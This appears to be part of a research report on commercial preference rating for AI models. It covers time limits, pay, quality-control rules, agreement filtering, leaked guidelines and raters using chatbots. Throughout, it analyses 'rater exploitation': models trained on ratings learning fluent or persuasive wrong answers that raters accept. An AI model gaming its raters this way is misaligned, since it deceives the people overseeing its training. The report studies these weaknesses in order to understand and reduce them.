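Ratings used only for evaluation can still favor persuasive models, because a company may choose which version to release by how well raters like it. Suppose it has ten candidates whose approval scores depend equally on two independent factors, the real quality of their answers and the persuasiveness of their errors. If both factors are normally distributed, the top-scoring candidate will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in each. This creates real pressure toward exploiting raters, but the company applies it only once per release, not throughout training.

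The task sometimes indicates what the ratings are for. Raters who rewrite bad answers into good ones are probably producing training data, while raters who compare a company's model with a competitor's are more likely to be doing evaluation. Neither clue is conclusive, since a company can store evaluation labels and train on them later.

### The Surge leak and the age of documents

Surge AI is a data vendor whose clients include OpenAI and Google. In July 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported finding a set of Surge's safety guidelines, which covered how a chatbot should handle subjects such as medical advice and hate speech. Surge took the document offline after Inc. contacted the company. Futurism, a technology news site, quoted Surge as saying that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research".

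The guidelines were last updated in July 2024, a year before the report. This does not contradict Surge, which may have written them years earlier and revised them since. But somebody was still maintaining the document in 2024, so its age is a poor reason to dismiss it.

The claim about internal research matters more because, if it is true, raters on client projects may never have worked from these guidelines. Showing that they did would require a rater who remembers using them, a client's name in the file, or the same wording in instructions from a client project. Without that, the leak is good evidence of how one vendor wrote safety rules in 2024, but we can't reliably infer from it which rules were used to train any particular model.

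The company doesn't choose what gets leaked, but someone else decides which document to pass on or look for, and a reporter decides which passages to print. Startling rules about weapons or break-ins are more likely to be published than a dull paragraph on how to choose between two slightly wrong answers, though that paragraph would be more useful for predicting rater exploitation.

Material that vendors publish deliberately has the opposite bias. Surge AI's *Large Language Models*, an undated case study about Anthropic, describes how hard it was to find skilled annotators, build quality control and develop labeling tools. The case study is fairly good evidence that the two companies worked together, because a vendor would risk a valuable relationship by making it up, but its praise for the resulting data is advertising.

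The newest product mentioned on a page indicates when someone last edited the text, but the practices described there may be years older. This page describes Claude 3 as one of the most capable models in the world, so someone must have edited it in 2024 or later. But it also discusses Anthropic's 2022 research on helpful and harmless assistants, and the difficulties it reports could date from then.

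Rater work has changed quickly, so the date of an account matters. Contrary Research, which writes about private companies for investors, describes how Surge added rubrics (scoring guides) and verifiers (checks for a model's work), then moved into reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where an AI agent attempts tasks. The move toward agents began in 2024, and by September 2025 Surge had an internal organization to build these environments. A rater who chose between chatbot answers in 2023 and one who writes scoring rubrics in 2026 could both describe the same vendor accurately. Individual rules can change faster. Someone who interviewed a Gemini rater in November 2024 about skipping unfamiliar prompts would have recorded a rule that Google withdrew the next month.

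### One project or the whole company

Workers are the best source on the conditions they experience themselves, such as whether a timer was running, what the guidelines required and whether anyone corrected their work. They usually do not know what happened to their labels afterward. A Gemini contractor objected that the new rule on skipping could make ratings less accurate. This was a reasonable prediction from someone who knew the work, but the contractor could not see the rule's effect on the model.

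Much can vary within one contract. According to the Guardian, GlobalLogic divided its Google raters into generalists and "super raters", some of whom belonged to small groups with highly specialized knowledge. The company started in 2023 with 25 super raters. Most of the early recruits were teachers, and others were writers or people with master's degrees in fine arts or doctorates in physics. An accurate interview with a generalist could therefore mislead readers about how physicists judged physics answers.

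GlobalLogic is only one of Google's main contractors for this work, and Surge has also had Google as a client. Anthropic and OpenAI both mention several vendors. Reports from five people on the same project are strong evidence about that project, but they add little about the rest of the company. Matching reports from two vendors that serve the same developer would be more informative, because a practice shared by both vendors is more likely to come from the developer.

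Reporters mostly hear from workers willing to talk despite confidentiality agreements, and unhappy workers may be more willing than satisfied ones. Union surveys partly correct for this, since they can show how many respondents share a complaint. But a union reaches some workers more easily than others, and it has an interest in documenting bad conditions. Surveys also tend to combine people who work for many clients, so a typical time limit in a survey may not be the limit at any one developer. They are therefore better for finding the range of conditions in the industry than for describing a particular pipeline.

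### What outsiders know about three developers

The table covers models from 2025 onward, because older papers may describe practices that have ended. "Documented" means the developer has published or confirmed the point. "Unknown" means the developer has not disclosed it and outsiders cannot firmly tie any worker's account to that developer.

| Part of the pipeline | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
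|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies human data | Documented in outline: users, researchers, human trainers and unnamed vendors | Documented in outline: internal teams, several vendors, crowd workers and users who opt in | Contractors' ratings documented; details of their teams reported by workers only |
| Whether hired raters' choices train the model | Unknown | Documented in general terms for Claude 4 | Google denies a direct effect for GlobalLogic's ratings; otherwise unknown |
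| Raters' backgrounds | Documented only for some professionals who create data | Unknown | Reported by workers only |
| Current instructions to raters | Unknown | Unknown | One rule leaked in December 2024; current version unknown |
| Time per item | Unknown | Unknown | Reported by workers only |
| Quality-control rules | Unknown | Unknown | Reported by workers only |
| Share of the reward that comes from human judgments | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
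| Number of training rounds | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

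## Comparing the time raters have

Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes to judge an argument about a story and ten to judge a program. Comparing those times with commercial figures also requires knowing how each platform applies its limit. A platform with a five-minute limit may close the task after five minutes, expect raters to average five minutes, or pay for five minutes and let them continue unpaid. Each rule gives raters different reasons to check an answer or skim it.

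### Four kinds of time limit

Suppose the stated time limit is five minutes, and a fluent answer contains an error that a rater would miss in a two-minute skim but find in an eight-minute check.

A hard cap closes the task after five minutes, so even the most careful rater can't finish the check. But a rater paid by the hour gains nothing by stopping after two minutes, and can use the other three to test whatever seems most doubtful. Wen and colleagues' limits were hard caps of this kind.

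A target average lets a rater spend eight minutes on one answer and make up for it with a two-minute skim of another. The rater has to decide which answers deserve the longer check, and will probably pick the ones that look wrong, which fluent wrong answers don't. Raters with a target average may therefore catch more clumsy errors than raters under a hard cap, but fewer of the persuasive errors that make rater exploitation possible.

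A quota of 96 answers per eight-hour shift also works out at five minutes each. Raters can spend longer on some answers than on others, but anyone who falls behind in the morning has to hurry in the afternoon, when they are tired. If raters may stop work once they meet the quota, they have a reason to skim even when they are on schedule.

Under a cap on paid minutes, a rater can do the full check but is paid for only five of its eight minutes. At $15 an hour, that lowers the rater's real rate to about $9.40. Some raters will accept the loss and others won't, so the quality of the labels depends on which raters can afford to work the unpaid minutes.

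An average handling time agreed between an AI company and a vendor can become a quota for the rater. Chandhiramowuli's *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)* describes this in Indian annotation centers. The two sides agree on the average at the start of a project. The company bargains for a lower figure, and the vendor resists as far as it can without endangering the relationship. Managers at the center then track hourly targets, so workers experience the average as a quota. One manager gave six seconds as the industry standard for drawing a box around an object in an image. That figure doesn't apply to comparing two answers, but the bargaining might well be similar, whereas a laboratory researcher who sets a time limit has no client asking for faster work.

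### Limits in production

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the nonprofit TechEquity, provides the fullest recent evidence. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 69 percent had to meet "average estimated times", and more than half of this group felt the times were often too short for accurate work. More than 60 percent at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for lack of time, and 33 percent did so frequently every week.

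Skipping makes commercial rating harder to compare with laboratory studies. A rater who skips a long item adds no hurried label to the data, but the reward model learns nothing from that item unless someone else judges it. The same rater would have guessed in a study that required a verdict on every item.

The percentages also cover search raters and content moderators, but the interviews are more specific. One woman who worked on Google projects for a GlobalLogic subcontractor checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task, and her managers closely monitored how long she took. A colleague recalled a meeting where the person in charge of Google's rating projects told workers to bring their times down or lose their jobs, because the project was not yet secure. In that case, the time limit reflected competition for a contract as well as the difficulty of the work.

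A worker at Telus, another vendor, said that the estimated time for a task capped the minutes paid, so anyone who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task received pay for five. The worker checked YouTube videos for rule violations and was allowed five minutes per task, although a video could last three hours.

Lawsuits contain similar claims about Scale AI, a data vendor that hires many of its workers through the Outlier platform. Former worker Steve McKinney alleged that the company reduced or refused payment when work ran past a set limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) covers the same complaint, so the two articles are not independent evidence. Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, reported on a separate suit alleging that each task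 had a time limit and that workers were not paid for work beyond it.

Scale disputed the claims against it, and because the parties settled, no trial tested them. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article on the website of the law firm King & Siegel, reports that a California court gave preliminary approval to a settlement covering work done in the state until February 28, 2026. That date determines who can share in the money and does not show that any particular timer was still running in 2026.

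Short time limits go back at least to the first year of Google's chatbot, then called Bard. A 2023 Bloomberg investigation, summarized in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, found that contractors sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge an answer. Google told them in its guidelines that they could in some cases rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search, and that they did not need to do a rigorous fact check. One example in the training documents concerned the right dose of a blood pressure drug. Giving these contractors more time might have changed little on its own, since they were not asked to check answers thoroughly.

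Other production tasks last much longer. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that some projects had a one-hour limit, after which the task expired and the worker was paid nothing. A rater who is still unsure after 55 minutes therefore has a strong reason to submit some verdict. The same worker had two hours to make a model misbehave, and earned nothing if the attempt failed. But on other projects, tasks were supposed to average five minutes, even when they involved reading an essay-length text, grading it and writing feedback.

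| Task | Time | Kind of limit | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: argument about a story | 3 minutes | Hard cap | 2024, Wen and colleagues |
| Laboratory: program | 10 minutes | Hard cap | 2024, Wen and colleagues |
| Google: some Bard answers | As little as 3 minutes | Unclear | 2023, Bloomberg, via Popular Science |
| Google, through GlobalLogic: fact-checking | 5 minutes | Monitored handling time | 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
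| Telus: video review | 5 minutes | Cap on paid minutes | 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Outlier: grading essay-length text | 5 minutes | Target average | 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Outlier: some other projects | Up to 1 hour | Hard cap, no pay after expiry | 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Outlier: attacks on a model | Up to 2 hours | Hard cap, no pay without success | 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity |

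The laboratory limits are within the range that workers report, so they aren't unrealistically short, but we can't assume that production raters always have to hurry. A bigger weakness of the comparison is that none of these accounts links a time limit to preference labels used to train a particular model. Google denies that its contractors' ratings directly affect its algorithms, and the Telus task was moderation. Google also said, in a statement printed by Android Authority, that its raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. Five minutes is plenty of time to judge the formatting of a short answer but may be far too little to check its facts.

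### How much a rater can read

A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 English words, which take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In three minutes, a rater who never stops to think can read 720 words, or about a fifth of the passage. The typical QuALITY science-fiction story, at about 7,000 tokens, would take 22 minutes, so the rater could read about 14 percent of it in three minutes.

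Suppose a rater has five minutes to compare two answers of 600 words each. Reading both takes the full five minutes and leaves no time to read the user's question, look up a claim or decide. If the answers are only 150 words each, reading them takes 75 seconds and leaves almost four minutes for checking. The length of the answers therefore matters as much as the time limit. If raters favor longer answers and training makes the model's answers longer, a limit that was comfortable at the start of a project becomes tight later.

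Even in three minutes, raters can search the source for a doubtful quotation without reading all of it. But finding out whether a genuine quotation is misleading takes much longer, because the passage that contradicts it may be anywhere in the text. A one-sided selection of real passages may therefore pass any check that raters can finish within a short time limit.

Comparing time limits by the share of a full reading they allow is fairer than comparing them in minutes. Wen and colleagues' reading task allowed about 14 percent. Five minutes is enough to read two 600-word answers in full, but covers less than 3 percent of a three-hour video played at normal speed. The laboratory limit was therefore much stricter than five minutes for comparing ordinary chatbot answers, but less strict than the worst case from Telus. The laboratory task's false positive rates are a better guide to production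 work with long sources than to work with short self-contained answers.

### Recorded time and imposed time

Some researchers set no time limit and record how long raters take. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes such a study. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories by language models. For each pair, they chose the better story on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall. They could not declare a tie.

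Readers took a median of 5.2 minutes to judge each pair of stories. The stories were about 450 words each, according to the study, so reading two at 240 words a minute would take 3.75 minutes and leave less than a minute and a half for six choices. A five-minute cap would have interrupted at least half of these judgments, even though the readers didn't have to look up sources or verify facts.

The readers' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest reader would have had to read about 500 words a minute, with no time left for choosing. The researchers kept this reader's verdicts. The reader was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and removing the verdicts changed the overall results by only 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as removing those of some slower readers.

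That check can show that a reader did not distort the average, but not that the reader was paying attention. Two readers agreed on only 53.8 percent of choices on average, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Overall, readers chose one group of stories 55.2 percent of the time. Someone who clicked at random would choose that group about half the time, so removing that person would change the total by only about one percentage point. There is also no gold label for which story is better, so nobody can test whether the slower readers judged more accurately.

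Even with gold labels, recorded times are weak evidence of how extra time affects accuracy. Suppose that raters answer easy questions in two minutes and get 90 percent right, and answer hard ones in six minutes and get 60 percent right. Slow judgments will be less accurate than fast ones in the records, even if the raters would have got only 50 percent of the hard questions right in two minutes. Careful raters distort the records in the opposite direction. They take longer and make fewer mistakes, but part of their advantage may come from skill that a hurried rater would not gain by slowing down. The two distortions can cancel out and make time appear irrelevant.

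A researcher can avoid this problem by giving comparable people the same task with different time limits. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) did this in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, with 393 people recruited online. The participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They received seven documents, some untrustworthy or irrelevant, and wrote an essay justifying their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes for the task. People in a pilot study without a limit took 20 minutes on average, so the shorter limit was half that average.

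The participants also differed in when they could use a chatbot that had read the documents. Their essays earned points for making valid arguments, referring to documents and assessing sources, and lost points for faults such as fabrications. Afterward, the participants judged how trustworthy each document was.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Correct on trustworthiness, 10 minutes | Correct on trustworthiness, 30 minutes |
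|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 35.3% | 44.3% |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 35.6% | 39.0% |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 28.5% | 37.7% |

People without a chatbot scored about twice as high when they had three times as long. Their judgments of trustworthiness, which are closer to a rater's work than the essays are, improved by only nine percentage points. Part of that gain may come from reading more of the documents, since participants earned nothing for a document they had not read. Extra time would also help a production rater read more of a long source, but it would not help in this way with two short answers.

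Extra time improved the essays much less when people had the chatbot from the start. Zhi and colleagues suggest that its early help narrowed people's own thinking. Their logs support this, since with more time, people who began alone added about two arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while people who began with it added almost none.

Raters are in a partly similar position, because they start with a model's finished answer. If that answer steers their thinking, a longer time limit will help less than the reading-speed calculation suggests. This is conjecture, since Zhi and colleagues studied essay writers, and the chatbot in their tests described the documents accurately. Raters have to judge answers that may be wrong. An experiment could test the conjecture by giving raters either three or ten minutes for the same pairs and comparing their choices with gold labels.

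Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking differed only slightly between the groups, even though their essays differed greatly. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask workers whether they had enough time. Raters may notice that they are in a hurry without noticing the errors they miss as a result.

### Fatigue and strain

A time limit applies to one item, but raters tire over hours and weeks. The seven story readers had a week for 60 pairs, which is about five hours of work at the median pace. Four reported no fatigue, one thought tiredness would have changed some choices, and two said "maybe". The readers' pace stayed steady, but a tired reader can spend the same five minutes on a pair while paying less attention.

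Commercial raters work for much longer than participants in laboratory studies. The workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed were paid for a median of 29 hours a week, which is about 350 tasks a week at five minutes per task. The median worker had been with the same employer for a year. A study that lasts one afternoon cannot measure how raters judge after months of this work.

Random mistakes by tired raters average out, but a bias they share does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that sustained strain creates such a bias, leading raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and postpone practical advice. The strain could come from distressing conversations in the comparisons, or from safety labeling that the same workers do at other times.

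Their illustrative numbers show how a small bias could matter. If strained raters produce 20 percent of the labels and choose the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would, that answer's share of all labels rises by 3 percentage points, for example from 50 to 53 percent. A reward model that fits these labels exactly then gives the comforting answer 0.12 more reward. With β, the optimization pressure, at 3, the trained policy's odds of giving that answer instead of the other rise by about 43 percent.

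Shared working conditions can also make a company too confident in its labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. These raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes any estimate of raters' preferences less precise than a company would expect from the number of labels, though it does not make the lean larger.

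All these values are assumptions, and the public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling rather than preference ranking. The paper's most relevant prediction is that raters will favor validating answers more as they see more distressing material. Testing it requires records that companies keep private, including who made each label and what that person had worked on before.

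Outsiders can carry out the rest of the audit plan more easily, but they would learn less about raters from it. This part calls for 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral subjects and ambiguous safety cases, with at least five answers to each from every model. The proposed pilot would compare three stages in the training of Tulu 3, a family of openly available models. It could show that a model became more comforting after preference training, especially in conversations about distress, but not that tired people caused the change, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that stage.

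## Comparing pay and quality control

Extra time improves a label only if the rater uses it to check the answer. How a company pays its raters and judges their work affects whether checking is worth the effort and whether raters gain anything by reporting errors.

### What each pay rule rewards

Pay per item rewards speed. Suppose again that a rater would miss the error in a fluent answer during a two-minute skim but find it in an eight-minute check. If a company pays $1.25 per answer, whatever the verdict, a rater who takes five minutes per answer earns $15 an hour. A rater who skims earns $37.50 an hour, and one who checks earns about $9.40.

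With hourly pay, careful and careless raters earn the same, so conscientious people don't lose money by checking. But bored or tired people can skim and leave the timer running, so a company that pays by the hour needs some other way to notice careless work.

A bonus for matching a gold label pays raters for being right, at least on answers that have one.

Whether a rater gets more work can also depend on their earlier ratings. If a vendor keeps the raters who agree with their peers, it rewards them for predicting what other people will choose. Agreeing with a reviewer is a better goal if the reviewer checks thoroughly, but a reviewer who skims will miss the same errors as everyone else.

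The prospect of future work can matter far more than a bonus. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the median data worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours, or $435 a week. If finding a similar job takes four weeks, losing this one costs $1,740, so a verdict that raises the risk of dismissal by one percentage point costs $17.40 on average. Five extra minutes of checking cost at most $1.25. Workers therefore have good reason to check if the vendor dismisses people for missing errors, but to conform if it dismisses them for disagreeing.

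### When most peers miss the error

Suppose a company pays raters a $1 bonus for matching one randomly chosen peer. A rater finds the error in a polished answer that 65 percent of the other raters accept, which is about how often Wen and colleagues' raters accepted wrong answers from the reading model trained with the task-specific reward. The rater would earn an average bonus of 65 cents for accepting the answer and 35 cents for rejecting it, so honestly rejecting it costs the rater 30 cents on average.

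Suppose a rater has not yet checked an answer and knows only that it is polished. If three in ten such answers are wrong, and peers accept 90 percent of the right ones and 65 percent of the wrong ones, then accepting is more likely to match peers whether the answer is right or wrong. Checking cannot change the most profitable verdict, so a rater who wants the bonus should skip the check even if it takes ten seconds.

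A bonus for matching a gold label can make checking worthwhile. A rater who accepts every polished answer without checking earns the bonus 70 percent of the time, while one whose checks are always right earns it every time. Checking is worthwhile if that 30-point increase in the chance of a bonus is worth more than the time and effort. If a check takes five unpaid minutes that the rater could otherwise spend earning $15 an hour, the bonus has to exceed $4.17. If only one answer in ten has a gold label, and the rater can't tell which, the bonus has to exceed $41.67. If hourly pay covers the five minutes, a much smaller bonus is enough.

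| What earns the bonus | Accepting without checking | Checking and reporting honestly | When checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a random peer | 82.5% of the time | 73.5% of the time | Never |
| Matching a gold label, available for every answer | 70% | 100% | Bonus above 3.3 times the cost of checking |
| Matching a gold label, available for one answer in ten | 7% | 10% | Bonus above 33 times the cost of checking |

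The peer-matching row shows a problem for the company as well as the rater. A rater who checks everything and reports honestly agrees with peers less often than one who accepts everything, so an agreement score would rank the better rater lower.

The arithmetic is the same for a preference label, where "accepting" means choosing the polished wrong answer over a plainer correct one. Real raters don't know these percentages, and many will report what they believe even when it counts against them. But a rater can learn from a few low agreement scores that objecting to polished answers is unwise.

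### An experiment with planted errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a bonus for accuracy on 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared beside a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the person marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually chosen the figures and planted the errors, and experts had already established the correct values.

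The researchers randomly varied three conditions. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate tenth. Half had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect, to test whether a first impression of the AI would last. They measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with an incorrect figure.

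The bonus did not improve accuracy, but it was a weak incentive. It averaged 7.5 pence per eligible participant, less than 4 percent of the basic payment, and people who doubted that they could reach the top tenth had no reason to try harder. Beck and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suggest that participants were already doing their best and that the task was hard.

The results for different types of error fit that last explanation. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling errors such as confused digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required them to apply the definitions of emissions. Those definitions were at the bottom of every screen, so some participants could perhaps have done better with more effort, but higher pay can't help people who don't understand the definitions.

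Requiring participants to type in the right value had a clearer effect. They flagged fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 68 percent with the requirement and 66 percent without it, and the researchers' regression analysis showed no significant difference. A company that tracked only accuracy would have missed the rise in the false positive rate (the share of errors accepted as correct), which is the change that matters most for rater exploitation.

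The first three figures had no lasting effect, but participants who viewed AI more favorably accepted more of its errors. About 1,200 participants had answered questions about their general attitudes to AI a week earlier. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the participants may explain the difference. Still, the result suggests that a laboratory and a vendor could pay the same and get different false positive rates because they recruit different people.

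Beck and colleagues' review also found mixed results in earlier experiments on pay. Performance pay increased engagement in some studies and had no effect in others, while higher fixed pay did not consistently improve labels. This makes it hard to argue that a laboratory result would disappear if the raters earned a commercial wage or a bonus. But the main trial had a small prize and one short task, so it is weak evidence about people who could lose a year's work.

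### Tests, reviews and other checks

A vendor can hide gold items, questions with known answers, among the ordinary work and use the results to give each rater a trust score. This is a running estimate of reliability that affects how much work raters get or how much their labels count. Gold items are good at exposing people who don't try, because someone who picks at random between two answers will get at least eight out of ten right only about 5 percent of the time.

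Gold-label tests are less good at showing which raters can resist a persuasive error. Judging by Beck and colleagues' results, most people would score well on a test made up of misspelled figures, even though they miss most errors of definition. Test writers can only include errors they have noticed, which tend to be the obvious ones. If an expert overlooks a flaw in a polished answer when setting its gold label, a rater who finds the flaw is marked wrong.

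In expert review, a more experienced person checks real labels after raters submit them, so no one has to prepare correct labels in advance. It works best when the reviewer judges the responses before seeing the rater's label. If reviewers must write an explanation to overturn a label but can approve one with a click, they have the same reason to let errors pass as the participants who had to type in a correction. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group flag errors and another correct them.

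Requiring written justifications makes it harder for raters to click through the work without reading, and lets reviewers see why a rater chose an answer. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay about training AI after a television career, describes having to justify each grade on a scale from 1 to 5. But raters can often find a justification in a polished wrong answer. One rater in Wen and colleagues' study cited the model's irrelevant statistics as a reason for believing it.

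Peer-prediction scoring tries to reward honest verdicts without gold labels. A simple version takes the rater's agreement with a peer on one item and subtracts the agreement expected by chance, estimated from the peer's verdict on another item. Suppose, as in the example above, that peers accept 82.5 percent of all answers but accept the polished wrong answer only 65 percent of the time. Accepting that answer scores 0.65 minus 0.825, or −0.175. Rejecting it scores 0.35 minus 0.175, or +0.175. A rater who finds the error therefore scores higher by rejecting the answer, even though most peers accept it.

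This works only because raters accept the polished wrong answer less often than the average answer. If they accepted half of all answers, accepting the polished wrong answer would score +0.15 and rejecting it would score −0.15. Preference labels have this problem when the software shuffles the two answers, because raters then choose the left-hand answer about half the time overall. Chance agreement is therefore 50 percent, and choosing the polished wrong answer scores higher whenever most raters prefer it.

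Another version, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks raters to predict what others will choose, and rewards choices that are more common than predicted. Suppose the 65 percent of raters who choose the polished but wrong answer expect 80 percent to choose it, and the 35 percent who find the error expect 65 percent to choose it. The average prediction for the correct answer is then about 25 percent. Because 35 percent actually choose it, the correct answer earns the reward. The method requires an extra question per item and several raters for each, and it fails if the raters who find an error assume that everyone else has found it too.

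### Agreement in commercial preference labeling

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the chipmaker NVIDIA controlled the quality of more than 40,000 comparisons. NVIDIA collected them through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, and released them for anyone to use. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries or regions took part. Raters of science and mathematics answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience in software engineering. For an earlier dataset in the same series, applicants had to complete a training course and pass trial assignments.

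Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers. They recorded which was better and by how much, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the internet but not use language models. The project removed raters who performed poorly.

Wang and colleagues then kept the three labels that agreed most on each pair and discarded the pair if those three still differed too much. They also discarded pairs for which any rater had judged neither answer valid.

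This filter removes scattered mistakes but strengthens shared ones. If five raters each have a 35 percent chance of choosing the wrong answer, most of them choose it only about 24 percent of the time. If each has a 65 percent chance, as with the polished answer, most of them choose it about 76 percent of the time. The filter then drops the one or two people who noticed the error. (This simplifies the real procedure, which also took account of how strongly raters preferred an answer.)

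Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and attribute this partly to the filter. The figure therefore overstates how well the raters agreed before filtering. It also doesn't show that they were right, since raters who are misled by the same answer still agree perfectly.

All this is good evidence that agreement determines which preference labels a company uses. It is much weaker evidence that agreement determines what raters earn, because a rater may lose nothing when the company drops a label. Raters would have an incentive to agree if a vendor counted dropped labels against the people who made them. The QuALITY bonus rewarded agreement with the majority, but the task was answering questions about stories rather than comparing answers.

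Raters who compare answers can also lose access to work without learning why. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker in India who compared pairs of answers for Outlier. After the worker had earned about $20 to $30, the platform suspended the account for an unspecified policy breach and paid nothing. The suspension may have had nothing to do with disagreeing with other raters, but raters who don't know what gets people suspended will probably favor the verdict that looks safest, often the one they expect others to give.

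### Pay rates

General rating work in the United States and Britain mostly paid between $15 and $20 an hour in 2024 and 2025. Nieman Lab interviewed a journalist who rated real chatbot conversations for Outlier. The Guardian's investigation, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, includes starting rates for Google's raters at GlobalLogic. For contrast, Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) gives a pay figure for data labeling in Kenya.

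| Work | Hourly pay | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labeling in Kenya | As little as $1 | 2023 | Fortune |
| Outlier, starting rate for a worker in Britain | $15 | December 2024 | AlgorithmWatch |
| Outlier, most of one American journalist's projects | $17–20 on average | From 2024 | Nieman Lab |
| American data workers, median | $15 | April–July 2025 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| GlobalLogic generalists, starting rate | $16 | September 2025 | *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* |
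| GlobalLogic super raters, starting rate | $21 | September 2025 | *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* |

Super raters needed a master's degree or a doctorate, according to Slashdot's summary of a 2025 WIRED report, so an advanced degree raised starting pay by only $5 an hour. Their pay was low for experts and is not a reliable guide to what doctors or lawyers earn on specialist projects.

Not all vendors pay by the hour. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* gives an example of Invisible Technologies paying per task, though for general annotation. Outlier pays by the hour, but workers told AlgorithmWatch that when they could continue past a task's time limit, they earned a reduced rate for the extra time. A rater who suspects an error near the limit therefore has to look for it at lower pay.

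Unpaid training reduces earnings further. The British worker spent 36 hours on paid work and 12 on unpaid training, which lowers the hourly rate from $15 to $11.25. Workers for Outlier who counted all their unpaid time estimated that they earned about $4 an hour in Portugal and $7 in Germany. If raters aren't paid to read the instructions, they have a reason to skim those too.

Laboratory pay is not obviously better or worse than commercial pay. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* received £1.95 for rating ten tables, which took about nine minutes. That is roughly £13 an hour, not counting time spent on the instructions. AlgorithmWatch gives the British minimum wage as £12.21 an hour. The amount people stand to lose differs more. A Prolific participant can lose one small payment and some standing on the site, while a commercial rater can lose most of a weekly income.

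### Raters who let AI do the judging

A chatbot can compare two answers in seconds, which makes it attractive to raters under every pay rule. Raters paid per item can finish more items, and those paid by the hour can avoid the effort. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, Cox reported that vendors had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI this way.

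Two contractors told Cox that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of them said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The vendor Mercor, which had hired two of Cox's sources, said its contracts ban language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. These accounts don't establish the rate of AI use, because nobody knows how many people went undetected.

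Some of OpenAI's contractors do work that resembles preference labeling. A week earlier, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described hundreds of people who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make the model less sycophantic. But the dismissals involved various projects, and ratings like these can be used for evaluation as well as training. The reports therefore show that AI use is a problem among OpenAI's contractors, but not how much of the resulting data is used to train reward models.

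OpenAI projects also employ people to review other contractors' work, and Cox obtained instructions written for them. Reviewers may not use AI or AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work, and must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious. These methods will mostly catch people who had AI write their critiques. Someone who asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a few minutes and then writes a clumsy sentence about it will be much harder to catch.

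Outlier has looked for more direct evidence that raters use AI. Forum user Infrapink posted extracts from an interview with a worker who had used AI on Outlier tasks and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. The worker searched random desktop screenshots taken by a program called Hubstaff. An anonymous interview copied to a forum is weak evidence, but AlgorithmWatch separately found that Outlier monitors workers with Hubstaff. Desktop screenshots would not reveal a chatbot on a rater's phone.

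As early as 2023, researchers estimated that crowd workers had used AI for 33 to 46 percent of the work in their study, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. Those workers were writing text, which takes more effort than choosing between two answers. Asking raters to justify their choices in writing may therefore lead them to use a chatbot that they would not have needed for the choice alone.

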